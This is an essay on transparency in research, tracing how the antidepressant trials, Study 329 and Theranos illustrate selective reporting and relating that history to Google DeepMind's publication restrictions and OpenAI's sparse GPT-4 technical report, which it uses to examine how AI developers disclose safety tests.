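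Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, the FDA judged 15 positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Companies left six unpublished, five of them trials of vilazodone. The other two appeared only in a paper that pooled them and handled dropouts differently from the original plan, which produced a significant result. If those two count as positive, 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) appeared successful, although the FDA had judged only half of the 30 trials positive. The published effect size was inflated by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously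 approved.

In November 2026, *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that a trial of a newer antidepressant had appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* as resoundingly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy, a doctor, had spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to show this.

### Study 329

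The antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) was one of Turner's original twelve drugs, which the FDA had approved for adults. Between 1994 and 1997 its maker, SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), recruited 275 depressed adolescents for a trial known as Study 329. For eight weeks they took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo, without knowing which. The two main outcomes in the protocol were the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the share of patients whose score fell far enough to qualify as a response. Under the protocol, a difference of 4 points counted as large enough to matter to patients.

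Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors published the trial in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. In their abstract, which the blog 1boringoldman reproduces in *study 329 vi*, they called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

According to Healy, a psychiatrist and long-standing critic of the trial, a company document became public at an FDA hearing in February 2004. By Healy's account, it acknowledged that neither Study 329 nor another trial had shown paroxetine working in minors, and proposed publishing the good parts of Study 329 for commercial reasons. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK the same year, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a writer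 at a medical communications company produced all the drafts of the 2001 paper. The paper's authors deny that it was ghostwritten.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, some of them about Paxil. The US Department of Justice alleged that the company helped prepare and distribute a misleading article, and held back data from two other trials in which the drug failed in patients under 18. GSK pleaded guilty to misbranding Paxil by promoting it for a use the FDA had not approved. The company called many of the civil allegations "either inaccurate or incomplete", according to Associated Press' *GlaxoSmithKline to pay $3 billion for health fraud* (2012).

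These lawsuits did not settle the scientific question. In 2013 a group of researchers asked companies to correct their misreported trials and publish their abandoned ones, and offered to do it themselves if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, so Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, including Healy, reanalysed it in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), using the original protocol and data.

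Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 1.6 points, well short of 4. Chance alone would produce differences among the groups at least this large about one time in five. None of the outcomes in the protocol showed a significant benefit. The only significant results in the 2001 paper came from four measures that were in no version of the protocol. According to the company's internal report, the four belonged to an analysis plan from about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but never received it.

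Their efficacy figures for the eight weeks matched those in that internal report, which GSK had by then posted online. The company's statisticians had calculated the results correctly. The error was in what the 2001 paper presented as the main finding, and anyone with both the protocol and the report could have found it.

The drug's harms were much harder to check. When doctors recorded suicidal thoughts or acts, the company could code them as "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original words without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also asked for the patients' roughly 77,000 pages of case records. GSK supplied these only through a remote desktop so awkward that in effect one person had to do the reading, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from the records they reviewed. They reviewed records for 93 of the 275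 patients. Among the 31 who had taken paroxetine, they found 23 adverse events that the company had never transcribed into its listings, 12 of them psychiatric. They concluded that paroxetine was both ineffective and unsafe in this trial.

The reanalysis has its own weaknesses. Some of its authors came together because they already distrusted the 2001 paper. The team chose records mainly from patients who had dropped out or become suicidal, so the extra events can't be used to estimate how common such events were. They also ran no statistical tests on the harms. They acknowledged the risk of bias. GSK maintained that the 2001 paper reflected its authors' honestly held views and was not false or misleading. Because the team made the data available to others, readers who prefer GSK's interpretation can check it, which nobody outside the company could do in 2001.

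The journal took another decade to act. It attached its first warning to the paper on 30 September 2025, about three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). By then other publications had cited the paper 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 without ruling on the science, and the journal had still not finished its review (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). Meanwhile, reviewers of the evidence have to allow for such papers. In August 2026, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) was still examining how much old trials with poor data affect the estimates for teenagers.

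### Who paid for the trial

Antidepressants might be an unusually bad case, because their benefits are modest and many trials fail. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, looked at drugs and medical devices of every kind in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

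Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often.

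The Cochrane reviewers also looked for common flaws in method, such as faulty randomization or patients missing from the results. Sponsored studies did no worse than the others on these measures, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reader who checks a paper's methods would therefore probably miss whatever produces the difference. The reviewers attribute it to the sponsorship itself, but their data can't rule out that part of it arises because companies fund products that already look likely to succeed. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. They found only four papers on harms, and the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Their search ended in 2015.

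More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Highly cited trials are more likely to be successes whoever funds them, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the 92% figure. Of these 409 trials, 359 had made available their full protocol, which sets out what the researchers planned to measure, but only five are listed as having data available to others.

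Company trials had few of the controls that Merton called disinterestedness. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. All these studies concern who funded the trial, but researchers' personal shareholdings could add a further bias.

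### Registration, results and raw data

The main remedy is registration. Before a trial begins, its sponsor enters it in a public database and states which outcomes it will measure. Outsiders can then notice if the trial goes unpublished, or if its main outcome changes between the plan and the paper. A 1997 US law created such a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. According to Turner and colleagues' 2022 update, the registration rate rose by 73% within five months in 2005.

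In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results in the database, whether or not a journal published them. Enforcement has been weak. By the time of the update, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and many journals that required registration still published trials that were registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues thought the new rules had probably helped make antidepressant trials more open, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of this without them. They would prefer journals to accept or reject a trial before it starts, based on its question and methods. More than 300 journals offer this, but few major medical journals do.

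*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence for registration from 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered in advance, only two (8%) did.

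They also looked at what the later researchers could have reported without being held to a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 trials had found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half might have passed for successes, not far from the earlier rate. This suggests that some of the older successes came from researchers choosing their outcome after seeing the data.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Every trial before the dividing line was unregistered and every trial after it was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations, such as a switch from placebos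 to tougher comparison drugs, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used placebos. A low success rate is also normal for very big studies. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such studies favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so the higher rate in the early trials may be what needs explaining.

A regulator with the full trial record can catch what journals miss, but it protects other readers only if it publishes that record. The FDA had the true antidepressant figures for years before Turner and colleagues compared them with the journal articles. GSK now has to post the results of all the trials it sponsors, and Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the complete set to assess paroxetine in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. Posted summaries would still not have revealed the adverse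 events in Study 329 that were never transcribed from the patients' records.

### Theranos

These rules bind companies that want a drug licence or a journal publication. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, operated for years without either. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. The company treated the technology as a trade secret and published almost nothing about it. At the time, the FDA generally did not review tests that a laboratory developed for its own use.

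In 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported, partly from former employees, that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Government inspectors found serious faults in its laboratory, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own device. A jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors in 2022. Some outside scientists had complained about the lack of evidence, but they had no paper to reanalyse. Only inspectors and employees could find the errors, and the employees had to break confidentiality to report them.

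### How far the comparison with AI safety tests holds

Frontier developers also choose which safety tests to describe, usually in a system card, the document they release with a model to cover its tests, risks and safeguards. If a developer ran fifty tests and described only the forty with reassuring results, outsiders could not repeat Turner's calculation, because no regulator has the list of fifty. Some laws now require developers to disclose information about their models, but they fall well short of making a company file every planned test in advance and every result afterwards. The FDA gets its files because companies need its approval to sell a drug. The journal editors had a similar hold over drug companies, which need journals to reach doctors, but AI developers can sell a model without publishing a paper about it.

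Applying the drug rules to AI unchanged would be a mistake. An antidepressant trial measures a score on a decades-old scale after a fixed number of weeks. AI developers constantly revise their safety tests, because models master the old ones and testers think of new dangers. A company bound to tests it registered a year earlier might be checking for the wrong things. But if it drops a test, outsiders can't tell whether the test was obsolete or the result was unwelcome.

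Drug companies also change their plans. SmithKline Beecham amended the protocol of Study 329 in 1994 and 1996, once to allow a smaller sample, and Le Noury and colleagues accepted the changes because the company had recorded them before it knew the results. They rejected the four extra outcomes because no dated document showed when the company had chosen them. An AI developer could likewise revise its tests as often as it liked, as long as it recorded each change and the reason before running the final version. It would need to register only the tests it means to use to support a safety claim, not every informal experiment.

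A paroxetine tablet contains the same drug today as in 1994, so a correction in 2015 could still help patients. An AI model may be obsolete within months, so even a correction a year later could come too late. But an outsider with access to a model can repeat many tests in hours, without recruiting 275 patients. The developer cannot prevent this if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Otherwise the developer controls access, and the version it sells may behave differently from the one it tested before adding safeguards.

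Drug trials and AI safety tests also differ in who gains from careless work. In a trial of whether a drug works, sloppy measurement tends to hide a real benefit, so the sponsor has a reason to be careful. In a safety test, the developer hopes to find nothing, and testers who give a model too little time or too few tools may miss a dangerous ability, which makes the model look safer than it is. AI safety tests therefore resemble the search for a drug's side effects more than for its benefits, and medicine's record on side effects is less encouraging. Both of Turner's studies covered only efficacy, and in Study 329 outsiders needed the patients' records to find some of the missing harms. The closest equivalent in AI would be full transcripts of the test runs, which developers rarely release.

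## Google: from the transformer paper to delayed publication

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which nearly all leading language models now depend, including those of Google's competitors. By 2025, according to the Financial Times, some of the company's scientists had to wait six months to publish a paper, and others could not publish at all. Google had once been open for some of the same reasons as Bell Labs. Its search business made enough money to fund research with uncertain results, and the scientists it wanted to hire cared about publishing. But the transformer paper helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business.

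### What Google gave away in 2017

*Attention Is All You Need*, which had eight authors, was about machine translation. Most translation programs of the time read a sentence word by word and kept a running summary. The summary tended to lose early words, and each step had to wait for the one before. The researchers replaced this method with a network they called the transformer, which compares every word in a passage directly with every other word.

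For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by the key of every word in the passage, which gives each of them a score for relevance. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. In the paper's notation,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. During training, the network can do this for all the words at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Developers could therefore train much larger models on much more text.

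The paper also gave the number of layers, the training schedule and the hardware (the larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors). The researchers released their code, so anyone who doubted the results could run it.

OpenAI used the design for its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model in 2018. Google benefited from this exchange too. When its researchers published their own model, BERT, a few months later, they made one version the same size as OpenAI's so that readers could compare the two fairly. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google built BERT into its search engine in 2019. He adds that OpenAI's ChatGPT, another transformer, later surprised Google, which declared a "code red" and reorganized to catch up.

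It is hard to say how much Google lost by publishing the transformer paper. Researchers elsewhere were already using simpler forms of attention for translation, and another group might well have reached a similar design within a year or two. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also points out that Google was slow to make money from the transformer despite having it first. Still, people inside the company came to see such papers differently. According to Márquez, a current researcher told the Financial Times in 2025, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

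### The "sensitive topics" review

Google began to tighten its control over papers before ChatGPT existed, when it worried more about its reputation than its rivals. Reuters described the change in December 2020, in an article that Insurance Journal republished as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The reporters had interviewed researchers and seen internal messages. Google declined to comment.

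Google already checked papers before publication for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Under the new procedure, which three employees said began in June 2020, researchers also had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics. Dozens of topics required this consultation, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal web page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

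In at least three cases, officials asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems shortly before publication told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products, including one to YouTube. A draft had also raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results and contribute to political polarization. The published version instead said that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It gave no credit to Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

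The reviewers had less effect on other papers. According to a source, company reviewers asked for a softer reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding foreign languages, and the authors made the change. In the published version, the authors say in one place that they used Google Translate and in another that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations, so a careful reader could still infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

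Another paper showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. Getting it approved took more than 100 emails between the researchers and reviewers. The researchers removed a discussion of how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but Google let them publish the finding. They had tested GPT-2, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the experiment, and lawyers could work out the legal implications themselves.

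Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said its scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. The three cases Reuters found are very few by comparison, but they are a minimum because Reuters found only cases that somebody was willing to disclose. The reporters also could not count projects that researchers never started because they expected a fight with the lawyers. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist and one of four staff researchers who criticized the process, said that if Google blocked publication for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "then we're getting into a serious problem of censorship."

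### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In late 2020 Gebru and several colleagues inside and outside the company wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper argued, among other things, that these models could disadvantage marginalized groups. Google told her not to publish it. By her account, she questioned the order and Google fired her. Google says she offered to resign and that it accepted and expedited her resignation.

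Dean defended the decision on scholarly grounds. He complained, in remarks quoted by Insurance Journal, that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He also said the authors sent it for internal review a day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Any academic referee might object to a paper that ignores relevant work, and an employer can reasonably expect people to meet its deadlines.

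Under universalism, Google should have held other papers to the same standard. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. One person's experience does not prove that Google invented a rule for Gebru. But if a company applies a scholarly test only to papers that criticize its products, it is using the language of peer review for another purpose. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" procedure.

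*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021. Google could not prevent this, because Gebru had left and some of the other authors worked elsewhere. Readers could then judge whether Dean's criticism was fair, which they could not have done if all the authors had been Google employees.

### The rules reported in 2025

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own research group, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory builds Gemini, Google's family of language models, and competes directly with OpenAI. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the publication rules began to change with the merger. Semafor reported in February 2024 that large technology companies had spent a decade luring academics partly by promising they could keep publishing, but that after ChatGPT's release the leading AI firms were asking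 employees to keep their achievements secret.

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times drew on interviews with seven current and former research scientists to describe Google DeepMind's new publication rules. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises the report, researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and generative AI papers that managers considered strategic had to wait six months. Three former scientists said the company was also reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or show Gemini to be weaker than models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

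Other papers were never published. ITdaily reports that these contained sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad. Google also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. This could be serious for the researchers, since other laboratories judge scientists largely by their publications.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), it said the changes were meant to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This could be true commercially, because a laboratory whose papers keep helping its competitors may eventually lose its funding. But it does not explain why the company would hold back an unflattering comparison, which gives competitors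 no new technique.

The Financial Times' sources were mostly anonymous, and scientists who have had a paper blocked are more likely to talk to a journalist than those who have not. Nobody outside Google knows how many papers it has delayed or stopped. Turner and colleagues could check the journals against the FDA's list of antidepressant trials, but there is no list of the papers that DeepMind's scientists asked to publish.

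Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, feared that the rules would affect much more than Gemini. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily again. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had already become more guarded with AlphaFold 3, which it published in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. It released the code for academic use six months later, after many scientists had protested.

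But she was probably too pessimistic about science outside language models. In September 2026, Google DeepMind was still announcing scientific work, including a map of the effects of every possible single-letter change in human DNA and a new weather model. An announcement can disclose less than a paper, but the company evidently still wants people to know about research that helps biologists or forecasters and does little for OpenAI.

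### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Nothing public suggests that DeepMind had dropped its 2025 rules by December 2026, and several of the pressures behind them have increased. In August its co-founder Demis Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who said his primary focus was a clear path to delivering "our ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In September the company launched the DeepMind Institute. Curi's *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026) describes it as a forum for Google's researchers and outsiders that aims to make complex research accessible to the public. Such a forum may help people understand the research Google releases, but it does not by itself give them access to unreleased research.

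Google may also have lost some scientists because of the rules. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers work, on whom the major AI laboratories hired for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind made 49% of those hires in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder noted that the fall coincided with the tighter publication rules. But of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep many of their methods secret. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public.

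In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many DeepMind scientists had signed a promise, as a condition of employment, not to disparage the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees discussed the clause, and that one said its purpose was to intimidate people even if Google could not enforce it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the ban lasts for life on paper, but that Google says it does not apply it to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. Older contracts remain in dispute. The clause matters here because, when a company blocks a paper, its authors are often the only people who could tell outsiders that the result exists.

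### Delay, suppression and changes of tone

These practices, which Google's critics often call censorship, do different kinds of damage. A delay mainly strains communalism. Bell Labs also kept the transistor secret for six months, and physicists could check the work thoroughly once the papers appeared. During a delay, other laboratories may waste money looking for something Google has already found, and Google's scientists may lose priority to someone who publishes first. Six months is also long enough in AI for a delay to do much the same harm as suppression. If a paper describes a weakness in a model that millions of people are using, the company may have replaced the model by the time the embargo ends.

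Suppression prevents organized skepticism because other researchers cannot examine results they never see. When the company suppresses results that make its product look bad, it also strains the norm of disinterestedness. A reader who relied on DeepMind's published comparisons of Gemini with its rivals would face the same problem as a doctor who relied on published antidepressant trials, when many trials with unfavorable results went unpublished.

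Outsiders can repeat many of these comparisons because Gemini and its competitors are on sale. An independent tester can put the same questions to each of them in an afternoon, so errors in Google's public claims about Gemini's performance should come to light fairly quickly. Such testing does not help with results that depend on something only Google has, such as its training data, unreleased model versions, or experiments that cost millions of dollars to run.

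Blocking papers about OpenAI's weaknesses is stranger, because Google would seem to gain from publishing them. Merton expected competitors with the knowledge and motive to find scientists' mistakes to keep them honest. Few people are better qualified to find a flaw in one company's model than the researchers who build another's. If they keep quiet so that their employer doesn't look hostile, users of the flawed model aren't warned, and university researchers may not have the computing power to find the problem themselves.

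A change of tone does less harm when the evidence stays in the paper. The Harry Potter study lost some sentences about the law, but readers could still repeat the experiment and disagree with the wording. The paper on recommendation systems suffered more. Its authors removed the product's name and reversed the draft's emphasis, and readers could not know about either change. Both cases strained the norm of disinterestedness in Merton's institutional sense, because the reviewers who asked for the changes worked for the company whose reputation was at stake and did not have to defend their reasons to other scientists.

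### Counting what companies publish

The evidence about Google comes from leaked messages and anonymous interviews. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, covers far more companies in much less detail. According to Eastwood's summary of a *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. Companies have since taken the lead because they have more computing power and data, which makes it easier for them to hire talented people.

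In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) asked whether academics have begun to work like researchers in companies. He took about 9,250 papers in four areas of AI from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code, and sorted them by where the authors worked. Most had first appeared as preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. He then checked how many were later formally published and how long that took.

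| Authors | Share of the sample | Formally published | Average time from preprint to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 79.5% | 23.2% | about 1.0 year |
| Academic and company | 15.5% | 14.3% | about 1.2 years |
| Company only | 5.1% | 4.7% | about 1.3 years |

Academic teams were about five times as likely as company teams to get their work formally published. Houssard concludes that academics have to publish to sustain their careers, while company researchers can be selective and aim for prestigious journals. The difference in publication rates is too large to be due to chance. The difference in speed is less certain, since chance alone would produce gaps at least that large among the three groups about 9% of the time.

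These figures are weak evidence about secrecy, because every paper in the sample was already public, along with its code. A company that posts a preprint with working software but never submits it to a journal skips formal peer review, yet still gives other researchers most of what they need to find a mistake. Companies that publish nothing are not in the sample. Papers by company-only teams took three or four months longer to reach a journal, but they were already public during that time, whereas DeepMind's embargo keeps the work from everyone until it ends. Even the academic publication rate looks low, perhaps because AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences, which publication databases often record badly.

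When companies did share their code, it came with documentation and examples more often than academic code did, and more people had worked on it. Academic teams maintained their code about as well and answered other users' questions slightly faster. An outsider trying to repeat an experiment might therefore find a company's released code easier to use than a university's.

Houssard also found that academic papers covered a wider range of topics and combined them in less conventional ways. Papers by mixed teams resembled company papers in this respect, and their papers and code attracted more attention. He suggests that adding even one company author pulls a project towards the company's interests. Selection could also explain the pattern, since companies probably look for academics who already study what interests them. In either case, many of the academics with the knowledge and computing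 power to check a company's claims are working with companies and may not want to embarrass them.

Start-ups are harder to study, because many publish very little. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, complained in early 2015 that Theranos was promoting its blood tests without peer-reviewed evidence. He later led a study of other health companies worth at least a billion dollars. MedCity News reports that it covered 18 private companies and 29 that had since gone public or been sold. The private companies had published 425 papers, of which 34 (8%) were highly cited, and the others had published 413, of which 47 (11%) were highly cited. According to Healthcare Dive, Intarcia Therapeutics, valued at $5.5 billion, had published six papers on its main product, none with more than 50 citations.

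In July 2026 Ioannidis and colleagues released a preprint that applied this approach to 317 highly valued AI start-ups. They did not count blog posts or technical reports, which developers write about their own models and usually release without peer review. This exclusion matters much more in AI than in medicine. An AI developer can release a long technical report, and even the model itself openly, and still have no papers by this count. Many start-ups also sell products built on other companies' models, and may have done no research that a journal would publish.

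Leaving such documents out is reasonable, because a blog post may be little more than an advertisement, and some technical reports omit the methods a reader would need to check the results, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4 in 2023. Counting everything a company calls research would have measured its publicity as well as its science. The count is best understood as a measure of how often start-ups submit their work to other scientists' judgment, rather than of how much they disclose. Citations are a still weaker guide because they measure attention rather than accuracy, and Schön's papers were cited often before anyone compared his graphs.

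Neither kind of count would have revealed what Google's researchers described. A company with more than 1,000 research projects in a year looks very open in any table of publications, and it would look almost as open if it had withheld its ten most embarrassing results.

### Does a company owe the public any science?

Many people in business would say that Google has no duty to publish its research. Its shareholders paid for the work, and nobody expects a soft drink company to publish its recipe. OpenAI used Google's paper to build a competitor, and if every company had to give away its discoveries, fewer would pay for research in the first place. Arora and colleagues support this argument with their finding that firms did less research when rivals made more use of it. Ioannidis himself told MedCity News that start-ups can have legitimate reasons for publishing little.

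This is a good argument for letting companies keep techniques to themselves. If DeepMind finds a cheaper way to train Gemini and tells no one, other companies lose the chance to use it, but nobody has to trust a claim they can't check, and customers can see whether the product is cheap. Ziman would have called this ordinary proprietary science. A general duty to publish would also be very hard to define, because a large company produces thousands of small findings that no outsider would read.

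The argument is much weaker when a company asks people to rely on its findings. In the health study, Ioannidis and his co-authors did not want start-ups to spend excessive resources on papers, but they thought a firm whose products will affect patients' health should do more than market them. Healthcare Dive quotes their view that sharing data confidentially with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community". In their view, the obligation comes from the product's effect on other people, regardless of who paid for the research.

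This would leave Google free to keep the next transformer secret, but not to advertise Gemini as better or safer than its rivals while withholding its own scientists' evidence to the contrary. A company can often publish a model's failure rate on a test, and let outsiders repeat the test, without explaining how it trained the model.

Some findings are harder to divide this way, because a detailed account of why a model fails may also reveal how it works, and a published vulnerability may help an attacker before the company can fix it. Security researchers usually handle the second problem by warning the company privately and publishing after a fixed period. A six-month embargo could serve the same purpose if Google applied it to flaws it was fixing and published the papers when the embargo ended. The embargo the Financial Times described was instead meant to keep useful ideas from competitors,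 and the papers that made Gemini look bad had no publication date.

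## The GPT-4 technical report and the peer review of DeepSeek-R1

The public learned of Google's publication rules mostly from leaks, but OpenAI openly listed what it was leaving out when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* after peer review, apparently a first for a major language model. Neither company released its training data, but outsiders could check much more of what DeepSeek claimed because they had the model itself and a detailed account of its training.

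### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the model was made in two sentences. GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) using public data, such as web pages, and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The company gave no further details of the architecture, including the model's size, or of the hardware, the amount of computing, the dataset or the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. It also planned to share technical details with more third parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

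Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could easily do a lot of harm. OpenAI's long 2020 research paper on GPT-3, the previous generation, had given the model's size and training data. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), which compares the documents OpenAI issued with each generation, treats the GPT-4 report as a halfway point because it described what the model could do but not its architecture or training compute.

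The omissions weaken even the result to which OpenAI gave most prominence, that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to small models, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, shortly after GPT-4's own training began, and the prediction turned out to be accurate.

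Forecasting a model's abilities matters for safety because it gives the developer time to prepare for them. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, did not give the fitted constants, and showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the point lies on the curve, but they cannot repeat the calculation or find out whether OpenAI tried other curves first. The company also made predictions for a programming test and recorded them before training finished, much as drug companies register trials, but not in a public registry. It did report that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group of problems.

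### Checking one safety claim

OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content, such as instructions for making a bomb. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 50 of every 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have complied with 9.

Anyone with access to both models could test this roughly by writing a few hundred forbidden requests, sending them to each model and counting the answers, at the risk of having their account suspended. This would probably have confirmed that GPT-4 refused more often, but it could not have confirmed the 82%, which depends on the requests OpenAI used. The company printed only a few examples of these and, where it gave the figure, did not explain whether people or a program had judged the answers.

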